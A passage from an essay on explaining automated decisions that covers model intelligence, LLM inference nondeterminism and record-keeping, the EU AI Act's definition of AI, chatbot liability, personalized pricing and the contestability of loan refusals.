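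Chen and colleagues sort the evidence on whether models are intelligent into three levels, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues held that models had reached the lower two levels, which is more than we require to consider a person intelligent.

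A result from nine months later bears on the highest level. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

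The proof is strong evidence against the claim that models only recombine their training text and therefore must fail on truly new problems, although Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. The proof doesn't affect Searle's argument, because Searle's room already gives perfect answers. Anyone who finds Searle convincing will say that Claude did its part of the proof without understanding it.

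An explanation of the model can matter little when the output includes its own justification, as a computer-checked proof does. Mathematicians can confirm that every step of the proof is valid without knowing how Claude came up with it. A loan refusal includes no comparable justification, so the applicant has to ask how the lender reached it.

The philosopher Ali Hasan, also on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues, in their *Nature* article, equate having a model of the world with being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. A Chinese room with the right rulebook could answer such questions, and Hasan says they don't address the conflict with Searle. Another philosopher, Will Conner, thinks they treat agency too quickly. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only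 when asked.

The gap over agency matters more for explanation. In the ordinary sense, a person's reason is what they act on to achieve an aim, and a system could answer every question correctly without having any aims. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks whether a model represents itself as taking one step in order to achieve another, or only produces steps that lead to it. Experiments on a model's internal steps, such as those that test attribution graphs, seem better suited to answering this than exam results.

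### Describing the mechanism and describing the capacity

A model may be both intelligent and a fixed procedure. In 1982, the vision researcher David Marr distinguished between what a system computes and why, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59, it computes a sum, it does so by combining an approximate sum with a last digit, and chips carry out the multiplications this requires. "Fixed" describes the steps and the machinery, while "intelligent" describes what the system can do. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 therefore identifies the right operation, addition, but gives the wrong steps.

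Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is one way to decide when to speak of a machine's reasons. You can predict a chess computer's move by tracing its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that if treating something as having beliefs and goals reliably predicts its behavior, there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Searle would reply that talking about a machine this way can be useful even if it has no mind.

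On Dennett's view, the question is partly empirical, and the prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues come close to answering it. Observers predicted GPT-5.2's answers better after reading its stated reasons, so treating them as reasons was useful on average, but in the dilemma about the swerving car, its stated principle led to the wrong prediction. For the lender's table, saying that the model wants to avoid bad debts adds nothing to the rule that it refuses anyone with at least two problems.

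*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, criticizes the article's question more than its argument. The sociologist Elena Esposito goes further and drops the question of minds from explanation altogether. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2022), Esposito treats explaining as communication. People explain themselves by giving listeners something to make sense of and by responding to follow-up questions, without revealing how their brains work. A machine could do the same without understanding anything, and its users could benefit even if they didn't understand the machine.

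This fits what many recipients want and explains why a good conversation about a refusal can help more than a list of weights. But the experiments with empty and deceptive explanations found that communication can succeed even when the content is false. Somebody still has to check the machine's explanation to the applicant against what the model did.

### Does the same input always give the same output?

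"Fixed" is a better description of a model's parameters than of the service people use. A language model computes a raw score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Most services then pick a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a lender's language model chooses between "refuse", with a raw score of 2, and "approve", with a raw score of 1. It will refuse the loan 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

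This can make the results misleading for any method that changes the input and checks whether the output changes. If the lender refuses the applicant, corrects the spelling of her street and runs the model again at a temperature of 1, there is a 27% chance of an approval even if the spelling has no effect. An approval would then make the spelling look decisive. Comparing the probability of approval before and after the correction avoids this mistake.

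Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that this randomness is repeatable in principle. The program draws from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. At a temperature of 0, programs usually skip the draw and take the most likely token.

Even at a temperature of 0, outputs can differ. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further.

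The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides which one the model picks. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When He made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model the best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similar differences when the type or number of chips changed, and much smaller ones at higher numerical precision.

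Most of this variation is harmless. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) ran 500 questions 50 times each. The wording differed in about 1% to 7% of cases, but the answers were equivalent more than 99% of the time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five models built for quick decisions. Four made the same choice every time and the fifth did so in 96% of pairs, although the probabilities often shifted slightly. But the exceptions can be large. In tests for financial work, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found two small models perfectly consistent at a temperature of 0, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent only 12.5% of the time.

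*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs needn't be identical as long as the differences don't affect the outcome of the process. That standard is sensible for making decisions but too weak for explaining them. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are language models that call software tools in several steps. Claude Sonnet reached the same decision every time in 41 of 50 compliance cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 22. Someone who reran one of the other cases to find out how the agent had decided could get the original decision through different steps.

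Agents' behavior also varies because their surroundings change. They may retrieve documents that somebody has since edited, consult a memory of earlier conversations or query a live database. The provider may also change the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token in each reply. They detected 37 likely changes in 29 of the models. Their method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software, but any of these can alter an output. It also works only if the provider reveals probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the replies, using prompts on which the model is close to a tie between tokens.

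Small changes matter most near a cutoff. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a credit model that refused an applicant. A routine refresh of the model then moved the applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold. An auditor with only the new model couldn't reproduce the refusal, and the new model's explanation didn't account for it. Replaying the preserved evidence recovered the refusal.

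### What to record

Hydari and Iqbal show why exact replay is possible if every condition matches. The same parameters, text and arithmetic give the same probabilities, and the same generator state gives the same draw. The next token is then the same, so the text for the following step is too, and so on to the end. To reproduce one output, an institution would need to keep:

| Source of variation | What to record |
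| --- | --- |
| Input | the feature values, or the complete text the model received, including instructions, retrieved documents and memory |
| Model | a copy of the parameters or the exact version, and the program that splits text into tokens |
| Sampling | the temperature, other settings and the state of the random number generator |
| Computation | the software, hardware, numerical precision and batch size |
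| Tools | every request and everything that came back |
| Decision | the output, any retries, the rules that turned it into an action, and the cutoff |

For the loan table, the three feature values, the model version and the cutoff are enough to reproduce a decision. A bank that rents a language model can't reproduce its decisions nearly as reliably, because the provider keeps the parameters and controls the batches. Han warns that requesting a fixed version doesn't preserve everything that affected the output. The bank should at least keep the original output and, if the provider supplies them, the probabilities, which show how close the decision was.

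But reproducibility is no sign of quality. Han also describes a system that gave perfectly repeatable results on real credit applications but had stopped distinguishing between applicants. Variation isn't a sign of intelligence either, since the results of rolling dice also vary.

### Does the model "infer"?

The dispute arises in European Union law because the AI Act applies to AI systems, and a system qualifies only if it can infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, contrasts such systems with software that only executes rules written by people.

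The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated July 29, 2025, interpret inference broadly to include the building of a system. A spam filter therefore qualifies as an AI system because it learned from labeled emails. The AI Act says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment, and the Commission takes this to mean that learning in use is optional. A model whose parameters stay fixed after deployment can still be an AI system. So can early expert systems for medical diagnosis, such as MYCIN, because they draw conclusions from encoded knowledge.

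In law, then, a fixed procedure can count as AI, and its origin matters more than its behavior. The lender may have an AI system if training produced its table of eight scores, but probably doesn't if a committee wrote down the same scores, even though every applicant would get the same result.

The Commission's guidelines become hard to follow where they also exclude some systems that do infer. The Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimization or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", because it considers that these don't go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that many years of established use can be a sign of this. It adds that such systems adjust themselves to run more efficiently, not to change their "decision making models in an intelligent way". It also excludes simple predictors that a basic statistical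 rule can match, such as one that always forecasts the historical average.

This passage matters a lot to lenders. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that regression is common in credit risk and underwriting. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission classes any AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings the Act's heavier duties. Those duties don't apply to a scorecard that isn't an AI system. Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines.

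The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, objected as soon as the first version appeared in February 2025. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers regression only as a tool for optimization. On this reading, a regression that helps decide who receives public assistance falls under the Act because it adjusts a decision-making model. ICCL also argues that the guidelines contradict the Act's recital, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modeling, and that the age of a technique should be irrelevant. The July version kept the wording that ICCL had criticized.

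ICCL's reading seems better. The Commission's examples are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, and neither involves a decision about a person. But a lender could argue that when the Commission says "those models" don't go beyond basic data processing, it means regression itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still referred readers to the earlier guidelines for the definition.

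### Should a machine have to explain more than a person?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues called it a double standard to demand a full account of a model's workings when nobody would demand one of a loan officer. The demand may seem natural if models are just procedures. Zerilli and colleagues reviewed evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, even to the people who make them. Using Dennett's terms, they argued that people justify decisions by citing beliefs and goals, not by describing their neurons, so explanations of a model's decisions should take a similar form. Olsen and colleagues take much the same position on Danish caseworkers and software.

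Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency* that some situations call for more transparency from machines than from humans. Their discussion includes automated transport. After a crash, a human driver's account of what they saw and intended may be the only explanation available. But the maker of a self-driving car needs to know which part of the design failed, because every car with the same software could fail in the same way. A lender needs the same knowledge if its model handles every application.

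There is also a practical reason to expect more of models, whether or not they are intelligent. A lender can rerun its model with one feature changed and learn that the refused applicant would have scored 50 without the missed payment. Nobody can do this with a loan officer, who remembers the first decision and may want to defend it. Researchers can send matched applications to many officers, which can show a pattern across officers but not the cause of one refusal.

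This advantage depends on good records, because rerunning a model that has changed tests a different model from the one that made the decision. It doesn't require the lender to publish parameters or trace neurons. A reasonable higher standard would be to keep each decision in a form that someone can rerun and to test the reasons given for it. This takes few resources for a tabular model, so a lender would struggle to justify refusing.

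### Who answers for the output?

Calling a model intelligent may tempt its owner to blame it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for a trip after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. It linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

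As Business Law Today reports, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this. It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no duty to check one page against another. It didn't have to decide whether the chatbot understood anything. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. The tribunal isn't a court, so its decision has limited weight elsewhere, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

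Pope Leo XIV raised the same worry about personhood in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address on October 30, 2026. He said that machines are instruments and not persons, because they have no body or experience and don't know from the inside what responsibility means. He warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". Religion News Service's *Pope Leo applies Catholic social teaching to artificial intelligence* quotes an earlier warning from his 2026 encyclical that institutions may hand decisions about credit and employment entirely to automated systems.

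The warning about responsibility doesn't depend on the claim about experience. Employers often answer for the mistakes of intelligent employees, so a lender could accept everything Chen and colleagues say and still be liable for its model. Chen and colleagues also connect moral responsibility with autonomy, not intelligence. Calling the model a fixed procedure can hide responsibility too. A clerk who tells the refused applicant that the computer calculated her score and nobody can change it leaves her with no one to argue with, although people at the lender chose the model, the data and the cutoff of 60.

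## What changes when nearly every person gets a different output?

People often challenge a decision by comparing it with someone else's. If a lender refused one applicant and approved another with the same income, debts and payment record, the first applicant can object without knowing how the model works. But she needs to find someone who matches her, and matches become rare as models use more features and return more detailed outputs.

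### Counting outputs and inputs

A lender that only approves or refuses applications gives one of two outputs. Lenders can also sort applicants into risk bands, score them or offer each one a personal interest rate, and a company can use a language model to write every customer a different reply.

| Output | Example | Possible outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | approve or refuse | 2 |
| Risk band | A to E | 5 |
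| Score | whole numbers from 300 to 850, the usual range for US credit scores | 551 |
| Personal price | interest rates from 5.00% to 30.00% in steps of 0.01 | 2,501 |
| Free text | 100 tokens, with two plausible choices for each | about 10³⁰ |

Two people can get the same output for different reasons, so the number of possible inputs matters at least as much as the number of different outputs. The loan model has eight possible inputs. A model with 20 features that each take 10 values has 10²⁰, or about 12 billion for every person alive. If all of these were equally common, a lender with a million past applicants would have a one in 100 trillion chance of finding one who matched a new applicant on every feature.

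Real applicants resemble each other much more than that. If two random people shared the same value on any given feature half the time, independently of the other features, they would match on all 20 features about once in a million, so the lender could expect roughly one match. With 40 features, the chance falls to about one in a trillion.

### No like case

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that those who hold power over others must apply their rules consistently and treat like cases alike. If no two cases are alike, an applicant can't show that a lender has violated this standard, and the lender can't use real cases to show that it has complied.

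The lender can still rerun its model with only the applicant's age changed, but she can't do this unless the lender gives her access to the model. She could compare herself with similar people instead of identical ones, but then somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the lender can nearly always find a feature on which she and the other person differ.

### Reason codes

US lenders usually give refused applicants the legally required reasons as reason codes, which are short standard phrases from a fixed list. The sample form in the federal rules includes "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". The official commentary on the rules suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

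A list of 20 reasons allows 6,195 different notices with one to four reasons each. If half of the 10²⁰ possible inputs led to a refusal, each notice would cover about 8 quadrillion inputs on average.

The difficulty appears even in the loan example. Suppose each of the lender's notices lists the two problems that, if fixed individually, would raise the applicant's score most. The refused applicant, who scored 40, would get a notice citing low income and high debt. An applicant with the same two problems but a clean payment record, who scored 50, would get the same notice. Fixing either problem alone would get the second applicant the loan, but it would not be enough for the first.

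Still, regulators can count how often a lender uses each standard reason, which they couldn't do if every applicant got a unique explanation.

### Differences too small to explain

Suppose a model with 20 features scores two applicants 59.6 and 60.1, and the lender refuses the first. Ten features favor the first applicant by a total of 6.2 points, and the other ten favor the second by 6.7. No single feature explains why one got the loan and the other didn't. An accurate explanation would have to list all 20 differences and would be of little use to a person.

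Every cutoff creates close cases. *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung 2021) accepts that general rules draw lines that lawmakers could just as well have drawn elsewhere. But a 17-year-old who can't vote knows that her age is the reason, while the applicant who scored 59.6 doesn't know which facts kept her below the cutoff.

With personal prices, nearly everyone pays a slightly different amount. On a $20,000 loan over five years, an interest rate of 7.34% costs about $17 more than one of 7.31%. Few borrowers would want an explanation for so small a difference. But a lender that overcharged a million borrowers by $17 each would collect about $17 million, and each borrower would be unlikely to notice.

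### A risk that one person can't check

Many fine-grained outputs are probabilities, and it is unclear what a probability means for one person. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) discusses an example from a 2017 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data about women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have grouped her differently and given her another figure. This is called the reference-class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of an outcome, and it isn't obvious which group's rate is the person's own risk.

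Of the ten past borrowers who had all three of the refused applicant's problems, four repaid, which suggests that she has a 40% chance of repaying. Suppose that five of the ten had been in their jobs for more than two years, and that three of those five repaid, compared with one of the other five. If the applicant has been in her job for more than two years, the estimate becomes 60%. Both figures describe the past borrowers correctly.

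Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases if

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Predicting 40% for all ten borrowers gives a total of 4. Predicting 60% for five and 20% for the others also gives 4, so both methods are calibrated on the ten borrowers. Only the second is calibrated on each group of five. Adding more features makes the groups smaller, until each borrower is in a group of one. The frequency in a group of one is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the loan ends.

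Höltgen argues that every probability depends on a method, including the choice of which facts about a case to consider, and that probabilities are useful because calibration lets people predict totals. That suits a lender with thousands of similar loans, because it doesn't need to know which borrowers will default. It helps an applicant with one loan much less. If the lender gives her a 40% chance of repaying and she repays, that doesn't show the lender was wrong. Equally accurate models might have given her quite different chances.

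The usual way to check calibration is to group everyone with the same prediction and count their outcomes. This fails when only one person has a given prediction, such as 41.37%. Höltgen's definition still works because it adds up different predictions, but the result depends on which cases the auditor adds together. A loan applicant can dispute the facts the lender used or the group it put her in, but she has no frequency of her own to compare with her prediction.

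### Patterns that appear only in pooled data

In September 2025, volunteers opened the grocery app Instacart at the same time and added the same items from the same store to their carts. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five such tests, which the think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the gap between the lowest and highest prices was 13% on average and 23% at most. At one store in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper, and 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total.

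No shopper could have discovered this alone, and comparing one or two items with a friend could have misled them. One shopper with the lowest total had the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots. At a store in Washington, everyone saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the "original" price next to it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

Pooling the data showed that shoppers got different prices, but not why. Shoppers' age, race, gender and income made no meaningful difference to what they would have paid. Instacart said it assigned prices at random and used no personal data in these tests. The results are consistent with this, though a study of 193 people spread over five tests could easily miss a small effect.

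If Instacart is right that it assigned prices at random, nothing about a shopper explains why her eggs cost $4.79 when someone else's cost $3.99. The company can only explain why it ran the experiment. Random assignment would also weaken Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, because high and low prices would largely even out over many trips.

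It wasn't even clear who had set the prices. Instacart said that retailers control their prices on its platform, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the price tests in December 2025.

### Personalized prices

In personalized pricing, a company uses personal data to estimate what a particular customer is willing to pay and sets the price accordingly. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that public evidence of the practice is limited. The known cases often involve location. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over prices that differed between its stores and their parking lots. In 2025, a San Francisco news outlet found that a browser set to Phoenix or the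 Midwest showed lower prices for New York hotel rooms than one set to San Francisco. A price that only one person sees is harder to detect than these differences, which a reporter could find by comparing prices because they affected whole groups of customers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has struggled to find out how common personalized pricing is. In January 2025 its staff reported that companies can use details such as precise location and browser history to target individuals with different prices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* notes that the staff's summaries were heavily redacted and made no judgment about whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from their release and accused the agency of rushing to meet a political deadline.

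Ferguson later became chair and closed the study. The staff had questioned consultancies and other firms that supply pricing tools, not the companies that set prices. The agency said it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the study (Smalley, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, 2026). In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to hand over information about their own pricing within 45 days. Delta, JetBlue, Instacart and Walmart all deny using personal data to set individual prices (Durbin, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, 2026).

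Since November 10, 2025, New York has required companies to disclose when they set prices from a customer's personal data, under a law that survived a free-speech challenge, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). The disclosure must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative objects that customers still don't learn which data the company used, whether the data raised or lowered the price, or what they can do about it.

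Under a policy the FTC proposed in August 2026, companies should disclose that a price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it and the type of data involved (Wolff, Libin and colleagues, 2026, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing*). Without this disclosure, a customer might think a price is a loyalty discount when it's actually based on signs that she has money to spare. The FTC's examples of suspect practices include charging more to people who are traveling to a funeral or may be having a medical emergency. The policy wouldn't create new legal duties, and Ferguson said in the FTC's announcement that the agency lacks the authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances.

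Suppose a hotel charges one guest $210 and another $180 for identical rooms. From New York's notice, the first guest would learn that an algorithm had used her data. Under the FTC's proposal, she might also learn that the hotel had estimated her willingness to pay from her past purchases. Neither disclosure would include the $180 price she would need for a comparison.

Several governments have decided to ban the practice instead. Smalley lists bans in Maryland, New Jersey, Connecticut and Seattle, and the New York City Council voted 44–5 for one in November 2026. The city's bill allows loyalty programs and discounts for groups such as students and veterans. Customers can easily understand these exceptions and check whether they qualify.

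### Insurance

New York's disclosure law exempts insurers and other regulated financial firms, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Those industries have long charged people different prices based on their personal data, though the amount of data has changed. In a statement quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Announces Inquiry Into Surveillance Pricing*, Ferguson called the practice "ancient and commonplace" in fields such as insurance and credit.

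Suppose 900 drivers have expected claims of $400 a year each, and another 100 have expected claims of $2,400. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $600 to cover its claims. If a competitor learns to identify the safer drivers and offers them $400, those drivers will leave, and the first insurer will have to charge the rest $2,400. Competition can therefore push insurers toward more individualized prices even if none wants to abandon the shared price. If insurers could predict every accident perfectly, each driver would pay the full cost of their own accidents in advance, and insurance would have no purpose.

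Insurance premiums are supposed to reflect expected claims, so an auditor can compare the two for all drivers and for particular groups. An insurer that charged loyal customers more because they rarely shop around would fail this test. An auditor has no comparable test for a retail price based on willingness to pay, because the seller is trying to charge as much as the customer will accept. But even in insurance, a driver who pays $2,400 and has no accidents can't prove that her premium was too high.

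### Are personal rules fairer?

Defenders of fine differentiation say that it treats people as individuals. In negligence cases, for example, courts judge everyone's carelessness by what a "reasonable person" would have done. In a 2016 article, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat proposed a personalized standard that would depend on each person's abilities and the risks they create, so a highly skilled driver might owe more care than a beginner. On this view, a single rule is a crude substitute for information that lawmakers used to lack, and it is unfair to anyone who differs from the average.

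Endicott and Yeung accept that general rules have this drawback. A single limit on blood alcohol lets some impaired drivers stay on the road and stops some people who could drive safely. A rule against driving while "unduly dangerous" would fit its purpose better, but the police would have to decide what it meant. A machine that assessed each driver in real time might avoid both problems. Endicott and Yeung don't object to this in principle, and they think machines might also score driving tests well.

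Endicott and Yeung do object when a rule is supposed to do more than sort people accurately. A model might judge people's competence to vote better than a minimum age does, but people should get the vote because they are members of the community. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz have proposed that when someone dies without a will, a program could infer from their data who they would have wanted to inherit. Endicott and Yeung answer that the law of wills exists to let people decide for themselves, and that satisfying their predicted preferences isn't the same thing.

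They argue more broadly that general rules make power answerable. An official who applies a general rule can cite it as a reason, which distinguishes the decision from a personal whim. If officials enforce whatever a model returns for each person, the state is responsible for demanding obedience but much less responsible for what it demands. People can't understand those demands as reasoned choices that someone made on their behalf.

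A model is also a general rule, because the same function applies to everyone, but generality alone doesn't make the lender answerable. Anyone can state the rule behind the loan table (refuse applicants with at least two problems) and argue about whether it is fair, but nobody could do that for a model with 10²⁰ inputs and no simple summary.

Endicott and Yeung write about governments, and their argument applies less strongly to a shop whose customers can go elsewhere. Lazar applies similar standards to companies that have enough power over people's options and prospects. Those companies would include a lender whose score most other lenders also use, but probably not a single grocer in a large city.

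### Justifying the policy

An institution that can't give a useful reason for every output may still be able to justify the procedure that produces the outputs. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that accountability requires an institution to justify to someone with real powers of oversight and enforcement how it designed and used its procedure. A king who rules carefully because he fears rebellion isn't accountable, since he doesn't owe his subjects reasons. Gillis and Simons want regulators to receive these justifications because individuals lack the information and expertise to judge a whole system from their own cases.

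The philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that the reasons for a decision should be ones that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their other beliefs. "It increases our profits" probably wouldn't justify charging mourners more for a flight.

This approach suits cases like Instacart's price tests, where only the policy is left to justify. But a lender with an excellent policy can still make the wrong decision about one applicant, for example because of a mistake on her file. Lazar holds that institutions owe explanations to the whole political community, but also expects anyone facing an adverse decision to be able to see the evidence and reasons and mount a defense. Oversight can also fail. Gillis and Simons quote a warning that accountability institutions can create "veils of legitimacy that mask abuses", but leave that problem for others.

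### Auditing in aggregate

An auditor with enough data can find patterns that no individual could. Suppose personalized interest rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and one group of borrowers pays 0.3 points more on average than another. With about 360 borrowers in each group, that gap is twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 10,000 in each, the gap is more than ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

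The auditor needs data from whoever sets the prices and needs to know each borrower's group, which the lender may not have recorded. If the outputs are free text, the auditor also has to sort the replies into categories before counting them, for example by whether they encouraged the customer to apply. This sorting may hide differences in tone.

A gap between averages also doesn't show which borrowers paid too much or prove that the lender did anything wrong, since the groups may differ in ways that justify it. Such a gap now has less legal force in the US. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) reports that in August the FTC stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, which are based on different outcomes between groups and don't require evidence of intent. An audit that found a gap could still lead a company to change its model, but the FTC would need more than the gap to bring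 a discrimination case.

### Using coarser outputs

An institution can also make its outputs less detailed. A lender with only five interest rates can publish the conditions for each, and borrowers can again compare themselves with others who get the same rate. But the lender gives up some accuracy, and the jumps between rates are larger.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each additional point lowers the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points. An error that takes one point off a borrower's score then raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the lender instead uses five bands of 20 points, with rates 2 percentage points apart, the same error doesn't affect about 96% of borrowers but raises the rate by 2 percentage points for the other 4%. The average increase is similar (0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.1), but the bands concentrate it on a few people. Those few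 have a much stronger and more visible reason to complain.

Legislators and courts sometimes require coarser outputs because they consider a distinction unfair, even when it is accurate. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that from December 2012 insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums. Young women, who on average have fewer serious car accidents than young men, lost a discount that the insurers' data supported.

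## Can an explanation help someone overturn a decision?

People who think a decision about them is wrong need evidence to get it reversed, and many researchers have hoped that explanations would provide it. That hope is also part of the moral case for explaining decisions. In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued that people have a right to explanation because they need it for informed self-advocacy, which includes pursuing their goals under an institution's rules and objecting when it treats them wrongly.

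Huang and Grote discuss one of Vredenburgh's examples, the case of Kyle Behm. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after an algorithm took his personality test results into account. The discrimination lawsuit that followed was based on the argument that the test was irrelevant to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions, in Behm's case bipolar disorder. This argument works only if the test affected the rejections, and nobody could have made it without suspecting that the test had affected them.

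Critics doubt that most people could use an explanation this way. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting one correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which institutions can't expect of laypeople. They would rather independent bodies established that models are safe. Taylor (2024) argues that explanations can miss what made the difference in a case, and would assess models by their effects on society. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that there is a right to an explanation. Others, such as Dishaw (2025), think the right needs a deeper justification than self-advocacy.

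Vredenburgh suggested providing case workers to help people understand explanations. Huang and Grote add that some explanations need little expertise, since children learn between the ages of about five and twelve to reason about how things could have gone differently. They also object that the critics' alternatives give individuals no role. This objection seems right for mistakes about one person, because a regulator can establish that a lender's model is accurate overall, but not that the lender has the right data about a particular applicant. It remains to be shown that an explanation would help the applicant prove such a mistake.

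### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) asked what evidence should make a lender, by its own standards, reverse a decision. They distinguish two kinds of wrong decision. A refusal is wrong about the person if she would have repaid the loan, and they call such a decision normatively contestable.

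No lender can avoid all of these mistakes, because it has to predict repayment from features. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x would repay, and let τ be the probability the lender requires. The right decision given those features is

d(x) = approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

A decision is epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x), the right decision given the person's features x. This can happen because the model estimates p(x) badly or because the lender has the wrong values for x.

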